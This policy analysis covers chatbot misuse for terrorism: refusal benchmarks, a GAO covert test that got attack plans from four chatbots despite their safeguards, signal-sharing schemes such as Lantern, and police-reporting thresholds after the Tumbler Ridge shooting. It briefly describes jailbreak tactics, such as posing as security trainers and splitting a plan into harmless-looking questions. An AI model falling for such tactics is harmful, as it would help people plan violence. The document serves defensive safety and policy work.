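Tech Against Terrorism calls its results a conservative floor, because a real user could keep asking. This is reasonable as a claim about what the models would provide. But the organisation wants developers to use its list of misuses in their own testing, so it has an interest in the benchmark being taken seriously. The findings would be more convincing if outside experts regraded a sample of the answers.

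In October the organisation reported that three in five of the more than 130 models it tested had failed, according to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*. A model failed if it scored below 90 out of 100, or if it gave even one complete, specific answer about a mass-casualty subject. Each model faced hundreds of requests, so it could refuse nearly all of them and still fail. A strict rule makes sense when one answer could help kill many people. The July figure was a share of answers, not models, so comparing it with the October figure does not show that safety got worse over the summer.

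### Two other tests

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, and CNN published a test of ten chatbots in March 2026. ASIS International's account quotes the complaint that the requests "should have prompted an immediate and total refusal". Tech Against Terrorism applies a different standard, which is whether the chatbot gave the attacker anything new. A chatbot that repeats something anyone can find in a minute fails the first standard but may meet the second. Both are defensible, since a company might reasonably want its product to refuse any user who has revealed a violent purpose, however little the answer would help.

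Developers run their own tests, but these are hard to compare. According to GNET, OpenAI's published safety documentation for GPT-5.5 treats extremism as a category of disallowed content, and Anthropic's for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 mentions it as a scenario for adversarial testing. Neither company defines extremism in these documents. Google's document for Gemini 3.5 Flash has no similar language.

In spring 2026, investigators from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, covertly tried to obtain complete attack plans from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* reports that they succeeded with all four, in less than 12 hours each. Two of the plans aimed at mass casualties and two at the electrical grid. GAO then used research, surveillance and interviews with experts to check whether the plans were feasible.

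The information was not new, but GAO found that the chatbots assembled it in hours instead of weeks or months. This finding is probably the best available answer to the objection that an attacker could find everything with a search engine. However, the investigators were professionals who knew what they were looking for and could recognise a mistake. Four successes also can't show how often an ordinary user would succeed.

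### Why a useful answer is not an attack

A person who gets a useful answer from a chatbot must still understand it, notice any errors, obtain what they need, avoid the police and go through with the attack. Suppose that 100 people with violent intentions receive a useful answer, but 95 give up or are caught, and four of the other five would have found the same information elsewhere. The chatbot would then have contributed to one additional attack, although a test would have recorded 100 failures. Nobody knows the real numbers, and they may be much worse.

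A controlled study could measure how much a chatbot adds to an ordinary person's abilities, which neither a benchmark nor an expert's covert test can do. Researchers could give people without relevant training a harmless task of similar difficulty, let half use a chatbot and the other half only a search engine, and compare how many succeeded and how long they took. The study would not capture encouragement, which may matter more than information to a lonely teenager considering a knife attack.

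Attackers who ask a chatbot for help also risk being noticed by the company that runs it. All four of GAO's attempts set off safeguards, including refusals, removed answers and suspended accounts, before the investigators found ways round them. Each company therefore had some sign of the attempt on its own system, but a user suspended by one could still go to another.

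## What shared information would help an AI developer?

When an AI company suspends a user for asking how to carry out an attack, the next company that user tries usually doesn't know about the suspension. The existing channels would seldom help, because they were designed to recognise copies of files, and an attacker's questions to a chatbot are rarely copies of existing material. The channels are more useful where files enter an AI service.

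### From the training data to the account

Developers train image and video models on huge collections of files, many copied from the web. Before training, a developer can hash every file and discard those that match the shared database. GIFCT does not dictate how its members use the hashes, so a member could use them to filter training data. The developer could also use the links in the database to keep its web crawler away from pages that host propaganda.

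Removing files that match the shared database from a model's training data would bring only a modest gain. A model that has never been trained on an Islamic State video can still learn from news reports what one looks like, and can combine a flag, a rifle and a slogan without having seen them together. For text, the database has only about 200 items to match against. Developers also have a reason to keep some of the material, because a classifier needs examples of propaganda to learn from, though they could use the matching files only for the classifier and not for the main model. GIFCT (2025) lists training on terrorist material among the safeguards open to developers, but notes that it requires complex and sensitive datasets.

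An AI developer most resembles a platform when it handles user uploads. If someone uploads an old propaganda poster to a chatbot, the developer can hash it and look for a match, just as a social network would. Some developers also let customers fine-tune a model, or train it further, on their own files. A customer who uploads several hundred issues of terrorist magazines for fine-tuning is probably building a propaganda tool, and even a few matches would give a reviewer reason to examine the upload.

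Hashes are of almost no use in the conversation itself, because people phrase the same request in many ways and a plan may emerge only over 20 messages that each look harmless. The developer needs classifiers, lists of terms and some knowledge of how other people have misused similar models.

Hashes also fail on a model's output, because a newly generated image has no earlier copy to match. The exception is an output that closely reproduces a known file, for example when a user uploads a poster and asks for a small change.

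Existing channels carry little information that would help a developer recognise an account. GIFCT's database excludes user data, and a police referral links to a post, which may show the poster's username. But people usually register with a chatbot using an email address or phone number, so the developer would often have nothing to compare with a Telegram username.

### Three requests from one user

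Suppose an admirer of the Christchurch attacker makes three requests to the same AI service. First, the user uploads the attack video and asks the service to crop and brighten it. Next, the user pastes in the attacker's manifesto and asks for an Indonesian translation. Finally, the user asks for a new manifesto in the same style about a different city.

| Request | Hash matching | Search for copied passages | Classifier |
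|---|---|---|---|
| Edit the video | Catches a copy close to one on the list | Does not apply | May recognise the scene |
| Translate the manifesto | May catch the full text, but probably not one chapter | Catches even a few paragraphs | Probably catches it |
| Write a new manifesto | Misses it | Misses it | May catch it |

The developer has to catch the video when the user uploads it, because after the crop the file may no longer match any hash in the database. A service that edits videos without checking them could therefore stop other companies from recognising a file they already know.

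The manifesto is harder to detect because GIFCT's process for hashing text starts from PDFs. A developer could apply the same algorithm to pasted text, but a hash of the whole document would not help much if the user pasted only one chapter. To find a chapter, the developer can split the original into short overlapping runs of words and check whether the prompt contains many of them. This check requires the document itself or a separate hash for each run. The Indonesian version would share almost no words with the original, so this check also has to happen before translation.

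Only a classifier has much chance of catching a new manifesto, because it can learn the themes and tone of such texts as well as their wording. But it would also flag a novelist's imitation or a teacher's example. The user may explain what the text is for, but an attacker can easily lie about that.

### Documents for training classifiers

The Repository of Extremist Aligned Documents (READ), a restricted library at King's College London, is one possible source of training material. In March 2026 it held more than 2,200 documents, including manifestos, essays and magazines (GIFCT, 2026). That is about 11 times as many texts as the hash database covers. GIFCT and Public Safety Canada, a government department, support the library (Seldon, *New Platform Launches to Expand Access to Extremism Research Database*).

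READ would save a developer work because it makes the text of scanned pages searchable and sorts documents under 25 subject tags, which could serve as a first set of labels for a classifier. Researchers and technology companies can apply for access, and GIFCT members can open the documents through GIFCT's online portal, Compass. However, GIFCT presents READ as a research library, and its announcement does not list training classifiers among the uses, so a developer would have to agree terms for that with the library.

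The library's four main categories are far-right material, manifestos, Nazi material and nihilistic violent extremism, which is violence with little or no political aim. None is specifically for jihadist material, which dominated GIFCT's hash database in 2021. A classifier trained only on READ would therefore probably do badly on Islamic State propaganda. Tech Against Terrorism's archive of about 54,000 verified files could fill much of that gap if the organisation agreed to share it.

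Any such classifier also needs examples of harmless text on the same subjects, such as history lessons, news reports and court judgments. Otherwise it may flag any mention of Hitler. Even a good classifier would raise many false alarms for each real case, because so few conversations involve terrorism. Suppose a service has ten million conversations a day, of which 100 involve writing terrorist propaganda. A classifier that catches 90 per cent of those and wrongly flags one in a thousand of the rest would flag 90 real cases and about 10,000 innocent ones. Fewer than one flag in 100 would be right, so the developer would need further evidence before acting against anyone.

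### Slogans, links, accounts and patterns of misuse

Other kinds of shared information could supply some of that evidence. Nobody seems to have compared them systematically for AI services, so the ratings below are rough.

| Information | Usefulness to an AI developer | Privacy cost | Risk of error | How fast it ages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document collections | High, for training and testing classifiers | Low | Moderate, since journalists and historians quote the same texts | Over years |
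| Slogans and coded terms | Moderate, and cheap to search for | Low | High if a single term triggers action | Over weeks or months |
| Links | Moderate, mainly for chatbots that open web pages | Low | Low if an analyst has checked the page | Over days or weeks |
| Account-level threat indicators | High when an identifier matches | High | Uncertain, with serious harm from each mistake | Over weeks, if the user changes accounts |
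| Descriptions of misuse patterns | High, for tests and new safeguards | Very low | Low if the developer tests them first | Whenever models or safeguards change |

Short coded terms can be ambiguous. Neo-Nazis use "88" to mean "Heil Hitler", but other people use it because they were born in 1988. A list of such terms therefore works better as an input to a classifier than as a ban list. It also needs regular updates, because supporters of extremist groups change their vocabulary once companies start to block it.

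Links are more specific, and an AI developer can use them to stop its chatbot from opening or summarising listed pages and to check links that users paste in. Supporters can disguise an address with a link shortener, a tactic that GIFCT noted in a report with the British Home Office on file sharing. A developer can often get round this by following the short link to its destination before checking the list. The list goes out of date quickly because hosts remove many of the files within days.

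A developer could use an account-level threat indicator, such as an email address or phone number, to learn that another company had banned the same person. This is the only information in the table that would directly address the problem of suspended users moving to a competitor. Mistakes with it would also be the most dangerous, and some are likely even when the original warning was correct, because people share phone numbers and carriers reassign them.

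Developers can describe a misuse pattern without sharing personal data. One developer might tell another that users are posing as security trainers and splitting an attack plan into ten innocent-looking questions. The second developer can then test the trick on its own model and fix any weakness. GIFCT warns that misuse often starts with signs that look harmless in isolation, such as an attempt to get round safeguards or the use of several models in sequence. A company that sees only one step of such a sequence will struggle to recognise it without help. Developers must limit the description to people who need it, because attackers could also use it to learn what works.

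Descriptions of misuse and collections of documents look like the best place to start. They suit what a chatbot does, and mistakes in them are less likely to lead directly to action against a particular person. Sharing account-level indicators could be worth the loss of privacy in a few serious cases, but it needs much stricter rules.

### Lantern, a working model from child safety

Technology companies already exchange account-level indicators about child sexual abuse through Lantern, a programme run by an industry group called the Tech Coalition. It launched in August 2023 after a two-year pilot, according to the Tech Coalition's *Lantern Transparency Report 2024*. By the end of 2025 it had 31 participants, including three financial institutions.

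A company that finds abuse on its own service can upload a signal, such as a username, link, hash or keyword. Other participants search for it on their services and investigate any match themselves. In one case described in the Tech Coalition's *Lantern transparency report 2025*, Twitch shared signals about a user it had already reported to the US clearing house for child abuse reports. Meta used them to find a Facebook account that seemed to belong to the head coach of a children's football academy in Britain. Meta also found an Instagram account on which the suspect posed as a teenage girl. British police later confirmed that they had arrested the coach. The figures below are from the same report.

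| Type of signal | Shared in 2025 | Share of total | Deleted in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Links | 574,702 | 58.4% | 18,243 |
| Hashes | 369,230 | 37.5% | 24,905 |
| Keywords and generative AI prompts | 32,729 | 3.3% | 609 |
| Account information | 6,941 | 0.7% | 453 |

Account information is a tiny part of the total, but it makes up most of the signals where the harm lies in someone's behaviour. It accounted for 96 per cent of the 2,375 signals about grooming, in which an adult wins a child's trust in order to abuse them. Attack planning in a chatbot is similar, since there may be no file to hash and the person is the link between services. The volume would also be manageable, since Lantern's participants shared about 19 pieces of account information a day between them, few enough for staff to check each one.

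In 2025 participants reported acting against 31,504 accounts, 27,646 links and 17,778 pieces of content because of Lantern signals, in addition to anything removed by the company that shared the signal. The previous year's figures were 102,082 accounts and 135,077 links. Although more companies reported in 2025, the drop is hard to interpret because reporting is voluntary and companies changed how they used signals and counted outcomes. The Tech Coalition also noted a decline in account information and wants companies to share fresher signals, because many old ones lead to activity that the recipient has already dealt with.

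Lantern has stricter safeguards than GIFCT's hash database, as it should, given that its signals can identify people:

- The Tech Coalition vets applicants, who must have staff able to investigate signals and a privacy policy that tells users how the company shares their data.
- A person must review each signal before upload and attach at least one label from a common list.
- The recipient must carry out its own review and find a breach of its own rules before acting. Lantern does not support automatic enforcement.
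- Companies must delete signals according to a retention schedule and complete a compliance review every year.
- If the suspected offender is a child, the company takes extra care to verify the signal and shares it only with the company directly concerned.
- Participants promise not to accept direct contributions from governments and must disclose any government attempt to gain access within 14 days, according to BSR, which assessed the programme's effects on human rights before its launch.

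These rules reduce the risk of a wrongful ban but do not show how often one happens. Companies deleted 44,210 signals in 2025, but that total does not separate mistakes from signals whose retention period had ended. BSR warned that a signal loses context as it passes between companies, and that the harm grows if several act on the same error. It also warned that legal pressure could lead companies to act on every signal automatically, despite the programme's rules.

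Copying Lantern for terrorism would be harder because companies agree much more on what counts as child abuse than on what counts as terrorism. A username attached to an abuse video is usually evidence of a crime in any country, but one attached to a speech by a Hamas leader may belong to a supporter, a journalist or someone arguing against him. A terrorism version would therefore need a narrower rule for which accounts to include, perhaps only those that show credible evidence of preparing violence.

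Lantern already covers some violent extremist activity. In August 2025 its participants began using a label for sadistic online exploitation, because violent extremist groups often commit sexual offences against children. They shared 171 signals under it that year. The label requires a sexual element, so it would not cover an extremist who planned only a shooting.

AI developers have so far shared little through Lantern. The 5,641 signals about AI-made abuse material in 2025 all came from social media companies. All were links, most commonly to apps that create fake nude images. The Tech Coalition planned a group in 2026 for companies with AI services to work out which signals are useful to send and receive.

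Some industries include governments in their exchanges. The Global Signal Exchange, which Oxford Information Labs owns and Google co-founded, combines data on online fraud from technology companies, banks and public bodies, according to IT Brief UK. Much of that data describes scammers' websites, phone numbers and cryptocurrency wallets. Including public bodies is riskier for users in an exchange about terrorism, where the data may reveal someone's politics or religion.

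### What developers could give to others

AI developers could offer information in return because they may see propaganda before anyone posts it. If a developer's reviewers found that a user had generated a poster celebrating an attack, the developer could hash the poster and send the hash to platforms, which could then recognise the poster if the user later uploaded it. This would work only if the user left the image largely unchanged. The poster would also have to meet GIFCT's inclusion rules, and a home-made image by someone with no tie to a listed group might not.

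Developers could also give platforms the links and slogans that turn up in misuse, and warn them early about new techniques. If users started asking a chatbot to rewrite propaganda so that moderators would miss it, platforms could search for the rewritten phrases. A developer would be wiser to describe the technique in its own words than to pass on a user's prompt. If the Stored Communications Act covers chatbots, sharing the prompt may unlawfully disclose the contents of a private communication.

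Regular summaries of misuse would often be more useful to governments than individual conversations. A summary could say which kinds of attack people asked about, in which languages, and which safeguards they got round. It would help officials decide what to test for without giving them anyone's name. Developers would have to avoid very small categories, though, because an entry such as "three users in Malta" might be enough for the police to identify those users.

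NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), from a workshop held by the US standards agency, distinguishes information sharing from incident reporting. Information sharing is a continuing exchange of safety knowledge among developers, researchers, governments and civil society, while incident reporting means formally notifying a designated authority. Summaries of misuse count as information sharing, and developers can share them without having to decide that any particular user is dangerous.

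Companies have little commercial reason to share much of this information, because a developer that looks hard for misuse and publishes what it finds will seem less safe than a competitor that barely looks. Publishing too much can also help attackers, a problem BSR raised about Lantern. BSR suggested publishing some information and giving the more sensitive part to a selected group. The same arrangement would suit AI developers if someone in that group could check whether they were leaving out embarrassing cases.

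### GIFCT's plans and how far they have got

The near-term plans that GIFCT's AI working group set out in December 2025 include a knowledge hub where members can follow threats and exchange information. It would start with a dataset organised around the types of activation in the Incident Response Framework. Members would also use the hub to share threat indicators and to write and test misuse scenarios together, so that developers could compare results. The shared scenarios would probably help AI developers most, because they would turn descriptions of misuse into tests that each company could run on its own models.

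Part of the hub may already exist. GIFCT launched Compass in 2025, which contains intelligence bulletins, guidebooks, a wiki on attacks and attackers, and access to READ. These are materials for staff to read, so joint testing of models would be a substantial addition.

In the medium term, GIFCT plans to map how users move between services. For example, a recruiter may meet a teenager in a game, continue the conversation on a messaging app and then send them to a chatbot that the recruiter's group has customised. GIFCT wants to identify the entry points and the services that connect them, without compromising personal information. It intends to start with pilots among its members, focusing on propaganda and recruitment.

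The privacy promise limits what such a map can do. GIFCT could count how often links on one service lead to another, and an AI developer could learn from those counts where its riskier users tend to come from. But GIFCT could not tell the developer that a new customer had been banned by a gaming company the day before, because that would require linking the person's accounts. If GIFCT wants the map to do both, it will need safeguards closer to Lantern's.

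The Signals Community of Practice is doing some of the groundwork in 2026 on audio, links and user journeys. According to Gilmour (2026) in *Investigators Community of Practice Outputs Support Member T&S Efforts*, this work takes up gaps that the 2025 investigators' group identified. The Signals group is mainly for companies' technical staff. GIFCT's *Year Six Working Groups* says that companies still working towards membership can take part, so an AI developer need not wait until it is a member.

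Progress has been too slow for anyone to count on these tools yet. GIFCT has drafted a confidentiality agreement for the wider exchange, but in August 2026 its article *Bridging Sectors* still described the signals group as a way to explore what members need. At the member forum in November, Fink, GIFCT's executive director, said the organisation was "evolving" its technical tools in response to those needs. GIFCT's *Technical Products* says the organisation builds new capabilities at trial or prototype level, so a small pilot is more likely to come next than a finished system.

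### After someone downloads the model

None of this affects a person who runs an open-weight model on their own computer. The developer has no account to suspend and cannot see the files the user gives the model or the text it produces, so a warning from another company about that user would be useless to it. The developer also cannot make the user install a new classifier or an updated list of terms.

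Before releasing a model, a developer can use shared information to remove known propaganda from the training data, test the model against misuse that others have described, and decide whether the results are good enough to publish it. But someone with the model's files can strip out its safeguards or retrain it on the material the developer removed.

A company that runs an open-weight model on its own servers for customers can check uploads, conversations and accounts like any other AI service. If the user runs the model at home, companies can detect misuse only when something leaves that computer. A platform may recognise propaganda once the user posts it, but a plan that the user never posts or sends will not appear in any company's records.

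## When should an AI developer report a user to the police?

If someone describes a planned attack to a chatbot that runs on the developer's servers, the developer may be the only outsider who can find out. The developer can refuse to help, close the account or tell the police. Much of the debate about telling the police began with one case in Canada.

### The Tumbler Ridge account

In June 2025 OpenAI's automated systems flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, who had described scenarios involving gun violence. About a dozen employees then reviewed the posts, according to *Closing the Reporting Gap*. The Associated Press' *Canada school shooter's ChatGPT account flagged months ago* (2026) reports that OpenAI banned the account for "furtherance of violent activities" and considered alerting the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) but decided against it.

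On 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar, who was 18, shot dead her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed five students and a teacher's aide at the local secondary school before killing herself, the Lethbridge Herald (2026) reported. OpenAI contacted the police after the shootings.

News reports describe the attack as a mass shooting, not as terrorism, and their accounts of the June conversations mention guns but no political or religious cause. The case is still relevant to terrorism because a developer's reviewers have to judge whether a user who writes about killing people means it, whatever the motive. The motive may come up late in the conversation or never. A duty to report only terrorists would probably not have covered this account.

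Canadian ministers summoned OpenAI to Ottawa two weeks after the attack and said afterwards that they were disappointed. Two days later Ann O'Leary (2026), the company's vice-president of global policy, wrote to Evan Solomon, the minister for AI. She said that the reviewers had not found "credible and imminent planning", OpenAI's threshold for going to the police. She added that the company had since made its criteria more flexible and would report the account if it found it today.

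O’Leary disclosed a second failure too. OpenAI had a system for catching banned users who came back, but Van Rootselaar opened another account and the company discovered it only after her name became public. The letter made four main commitments:

- OpenAI would work with the Canadian government and outside experts on its criteria, and be transparent about its reports to the police.
- It would set up direct contacts with Canadian police forces.
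- ChatGPT would direct users in distress to help in their own area.
- The company would get better at detecting banned users who return, and would periodically reassess how readily its automated systems flag possible violence.

The promise of direct contacts addressed a basic problem. According to the provincial government, two days after the attack OpenAI asked it for a contact at the RCMP. *AI minister wants more clarity on OpenAI's changes after Tumbler Ridge* (Global News, 2026) reports that Solomon was not satisfied with the letter as a whole because it lacked a detailed plan for carrying out its commitments.

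### What counts as imminent

The attack came more than seven months after the ban. Even a reviewer who knew the date would have had trouble calling it imminent in June. Better judgement about the user would therefore not have been enough, because the old threshold excluded an attack that far away.

OpenAI has since changed its published wording, though less than one might expect. In August 2025, *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) said the company "may refer" a case to the police if reviewers found an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others. By April 2026, *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) said OpenAI does notify the police when conversations indicate an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others". The newer text adds that such a risk may exist even if the user never mentions a target, a method or a time. But "imminent" can't mean much more than "serious"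 if reviewers may apply it without any indication of when the harm would happen.

Suppose a 17-year-old spends three weeks telling a chatbot about shooting people at school. The teenager names the school but no particular victim, weapon or date. The table applies several reporting thresholds to this case. One comes from the EU's Digital Services Act, which already requires hosting services to report some suspected crimes. Another comes from the duty of psychotherapists, to which OpenAI has in court compared its own position.

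| Threshold | What it requires | Would it cover the teenager? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI in June 2025 | Credible and imminent planning | Probably not |
| OpenAI in April 2026 | An imminent and credible risk, even without a stated target, method or time | Possibly, depending on how reviewers read "imminent" |
| EU Digital Services Act | Suspicion of a crime that threatens someone's life or safety | Probably, if the chatbot counts as a hosting service |
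| A psychotherapist's duty to warn, as OpenAI describes it | A serious threat against a readily identifiable person | Probably not, unless the teenager names someone |

It is hard to test O'Leary's statement that the June account would have met the newer criteria for a police report, because the people who made that assessment already knew what the user later did. It would help to know how many other accounts would have met the same criteria, most of them belonging to people who never hurt anyone, but the letter does not give that number.

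The letter also dates the change only to "several months ago", and the company did not answer repeated questions about the timing, according to Global News' *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today*. The new criteria were apparently in force before the attack, while OpenAI still had the record of the banned account. A company that loosens its threshold for reporting users to the police could apply the new version to everyone it banned for violence in the previous year. There are far fewer of those accounts than users, and reviewers have already read the worst parts. OpenAI seems not to have done this, or at least not to have reached the shooter's account.

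The company now describes a review in several stages. Classifiers, reasoning models, hash matching and blocklists first flag an account or conversation. Trained staff then read it in context and look at the user's behaviour over time. If they see signs of serious real-world harm, they pass the case on for a deeper investigation using structured criteria, with mental health and behavioural experts helping on difficult cases. The June 2025 account had also gone through both automated detection and human review, so the additional stages, though sensible in principle, matter less than the instructions reviewers follow at the final stage.

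### How many reports there are

OpenAI publishes how often governments ask it for data. The figures for the second half of 2025 are in its report on government requests, and those for 2026 are on its *Trust & transparency* page.

| Requests from governments | July to December 2025 | January to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| For account information without content | 224 | 620 |
| For content, such as conversations | 75 | 146 |
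| Emergency requests | 10 | 28 |

Emergency requests to OpenAI nearly tripled, but police make them when they already suspect someone, so they are a poor measure of how often OpenAI notices a dangerous user first. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed data in response to only one of the ten emergency requests, which suggests that it checks them fairly strictly.

OpenAI also says it sent 126,597 child safety reports to the US clearing house in the first half of 2026. The page gives no such figure for reports to the police about planned violence, although O'Leary promised transparency in the letter that February. Without that figure, nobody outside the company can tell how many more reports the looser criteria led to.

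A useful disclosure would include the number of reports the company made to the police, the number of accounts reviewers considered but did not report, and the number of reports the police found worth pursuing. The company would need the police to provide the last figure.

### A hundred planners among a billion users

Like a propaganda classifier, a detector of attack planners would produce mostly false alarms, because real cases are so rare. Suppose a billion people use a chatbot in a year and 100 of them are planning an attack. If the detector finds 99 per cent of the planners and wrongly flags only 0.01 per cent of everyone else, it will flag 99 planners and about 100,000 other people.

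It will flag 99 planners and about 100,000 innocent people, so if a company forwarded every flag to the police, only about one in 1,000 would be right.

Nine or ten people could read the flags in a working year, assuming ten minutes for each flag and about 16,700 hours in total. More reviewers would be needed if the detector judged each conversation separately. If every user has 100 conversations a year and the same error rate applies to each, there could be ten million false flags, and the company would need more than 900 reviewers.

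Accuracy is harder to achieve. If reviewers recognised 90 per cent of the planners and correctly cleared 99 per cent of the 100,000 innocent people flagged, they would report 89 planners and 1,000 innocent people. For half of the reports to be right, they could wrongly report only about one innocent person in 1,100. That would be difficult, partly because the innocent conversations they see are those the software has already wrongly flagged. A violent short story that a classifier flags as a plan may also look like one to a tired reviewer.

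With a lower threshold, reviewers would report more doubtful cases. The second column below shows the results if they recognise 98 per cent of the planners but also report 5 per cent of the innocent people. Each report takes the police eight hours.

| | Stricter threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Planners reported, out of 100 | 89 | 97 |
| Innocent people reported | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Share of reports that are right | About 1 in 12 | About 1 in 53 |
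| Police time | About 8,700 hours | About 40,800 hours |

The lower threshold finds eight more planners but also reports 4,000 more innocent people, or 500 for each additional planner. Some planners would have given up anyway, and the police will not stop all the others. If one in four would have carried out an attack and the police prevent half of those attacks, reporting the eight additional planners prevents one attack.

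Whether that is worth it depends heavily on what happens to the 4,000. Most people would probably accept 4,000 discreet inquiries to prevent a school shooting, but far fewer would accept as many visits by armed officers, some of them to the homes of frightened teenagers who had been writing fiction.

The common objection that reporting would overload the police looks less serious on these assumptions. Even at the lower threshold, reports would occupy only about 23 full-time officers worldwide. Overload would become a real problem if the flags came from individual conversations, which could produce up to a hundred times as many, or if a dozen companies reported the same people. A small police force might also struggle with a handful of reports that a national unit could handle in a morning.

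The estimate of 100 planners is the least certain number in the calculation. If there were 10,000 planners among the same billion users, about one flag in 11 would be correct before human review. The 99 per cent detection rate is also generous because people can hide their intentions, so the system could miss many more planners than calculated. Human review is still needed despite these uncertainties, but nobody should use a calculation like this one to choose a threshold without first testing the threshold on real cases.

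Police can also check things that a company can't, such as whether the user owns a gun or whether a school has already raised concerns. A report that looks weak to OpenAI may worry police who have already had a call from the user's parent. This is the best argument for reporting some doubtful cases, as long as the police make those checks before they visit the user.

### Should the law set the threshold?

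David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, wants a national minimum threshold for reports, with consequences for companies that ignore it. He told reporters that AI companies "cannot be trusted to set their own reporting thresholds", especially when they face no apparent penalty for failing to meet them. Under a common threshold, a company could not attract users by reporting less than its competitors, and the police would know roughly what a report meant, whichever company sent it.

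OpenAI's own defence gives some support to the worry about competitors. According to the company, Van Rootselaar complained about newer versions of ChatGPT after a series of cautious answers, wrote that she would use another AI model, and then reduced her use of ChatGPT by more than 90 per cent. If she did switch, a stricter policy at OpenAI alone would have done little about what she asked elsewhere. A common reporting threshold would help only if the other company was also monitoring its users' conversations, and neither measure would work for a model run on her own computer.

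Privacy advocates object that people confide in chatbots much as they would in a diary or a friend. In *The push to regulate chatbots after Tumbler Ridge is raising privacy fears* (Osman, 2026), Emily Laidlaw, a law professor at the University of Calgary, supports regulating chatbots but says that the government would have to define any threshold for reporting very narrowly, because companies could otherwise pass on intimate conversations at the slightest suspicion. Ann Cavoukian, a former privacy commissioner of Ontario, doubts that legislation will help, because she thinks governments that can demand personal information will keep finding reasons to demand more.

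Taylor Owen of McGill University replies that the companies already monitor conversations, but the public doesn't know how or on what terms. This is a good answer to people who think leaving companies alone would protect privacy, but a weaker one to Cavoukian, because a company that reads a conversation can ban a user, while the police can search a home and make an arrest.

Fear of a report might also stop people from seeking help. OpenAI accepted a version of this argument in August 2025, when it said it did not refer cases of self-harm to the police because ChatGPT conversations are uniquely private. But it can be hard to separate cases of self-harm from threats to others. Van Rootselaar killed herself as well as eight other people, and someone who is suicidal may express violent thoughts about others without intending to act on them.

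OpenAI says ChatGPT recommended professional help to Van Rootselaar more than 500 times, but this did not prevent the attack. Users who stop confiding in the chatbot because they fear the police will no longer see such advice, which is a loss for the many who would never hurt anyone. Fewer users would probably stop confiding if companies explained plainly that they report plans to hurt other people but do not report despair or angry fantasies.

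AI developers can also take steps between banning a user and calling the police. OpenAI can already notify parents who have linked their account to their teenager's if reviewers see signs of acute distress. In April 2026, it announced a feature that would let adults choose a trusted contact. These measures suit someone in crisis better than someone hiding a plan, since a determined attacker would not choose a contact.

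As another safeguard, a bill from Michelle Rempel Garner, a Conservative member of parliament, would have a judge rather than a government body decide whether the authorities may see someone's personal information. Waiting for a judge would take too long if an attack were planned for the same afternoon, but it could work well in cases like the one in June 2025, where the danger was serious but not imminent. The company could give the police a short summary of its concern and withhold the full conversation until a judge approved its release.

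### Canada's Bill C-34

The Canadian government introduced its own bill on 10 June 2026. The House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026) would regulate social media and chatbots through a new Digital Safety Commission, but would not require anyone to report a user to the police.

Under section 51, if a user expresses suicidal thoughts or an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, the chatbot must immediately break off the conversation and direct the user to a suitable crisis service where a human is available. Section 58 requires the company to submit a safety plan that sets out its criteria, "if any", for notifying the police and states how many notifications it made, to which forces and in what circumstances.

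Because of the words "if any", a company could comply by stating that it has no criteria. Legal 500's *An overview of Canada's Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* likewise describes the provision as a requirement to publish policies and statistics instead of a duty to act. The provision would still produce some of the figures that OpenAI's transparency page lacks. The public version would leave out personal information and anything that could harm a criminal investigation.

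British Columbia had asked for more than the bill offered. The province's attorney general, Niki Sharma, called the bill a promising step but said it fell short of a clear national threshold for reporting credible threats (Government of British Columbia, 2026).

Luke Neilson of the Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms, a legal advocacy group, thinks the bill already goes too far. In an opinion piece for the Epoch Times, Neilson argues that a company can recognise dangerous conversations only by scrutinising a vast number of lawful ones. Users might then avoid subjects such as terrorism, crime or mental health. Companies that face fines of up to 3 per cent of their global revenue might also report harmless conversations to the police to be safe.

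The first point is partly right. According to Osler's *Bill C-34 at a glance*, nothing in the bill would require companies to search proactively for harmful content, but section 51 would be impossible to follow without checking what users write. But the chatbot already processes every message to answer it, so the company could build the interruption into the software without an employee reading anything. That intrudes on privacy much less than a staff review, and less still compared with a report to the police.

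The argument about false positives is weaker because the bill doesn't require companies to report users, so they can't be fined for failing to. Any pressure to report would be indirect. Legal 500 warns that the published plans could become a roadmap for class actions. If a company stated a clear threshold and then failed to report a case that met it, the victims' lawyers could use the plan against it. To protect itself, a company might report more people or write criteria too vague to be used in a lawsuit.

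Section 51 would probably have changed little at Tumbler Ridge. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT was already recommending professional help, and a user can ignore a crisis line as easily as a recommendation. The interruption could do more for someone who is still undecided and finds a person to talk to at the right moment.

Parliament is still considering the bill. According to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026), a House of Commons committee had one day of public testimony left in early December and would consider amendments in the new year. Marc Miller, the minister responsible, says he is open to amendments, and the government has the majority to decide which ones pass. Any duty to report would have to respect the Canadian constitution's protection against unreasonable search, which the Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026) lists among the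 rights the bill already affects.

### The lawsuits against OpenAI

The courts may set a threshold for reporting users before Parliament does. Victims and their families sued OpenAI in its home state of California, and 30 more plaintiffs joined them in September 2026, bringing the total to 37 claims (Global News, *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*). Eby blamed OpenAI for the new cases, saying it had left mediation (The Canadian Press, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*, 2026).

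British Columbia filed its own suit on 21 September, alleging that OpenAI's review team recommended telling the RCMP and that the company's leaders refused. According to the complaint, "One telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy" (quoted in Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). The province wants damages to help pay for the recovery, including a new school. It also wants a court order changing how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence, according to Bot Mutiny's *B.C. Sues OpenAI Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026).

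No court has tested these allegations. The claim about the phone call will be especially hard to prove, because it depends on what the police would have found in June 2025 and whether they could have kept guns away from the user until the following February. OpenAI first argued that the cases belonged in British Columbia because they involve the local police, mental health treatment, gun regulation and schools. This suggests it may also argue that other institutions had chances to intervene.

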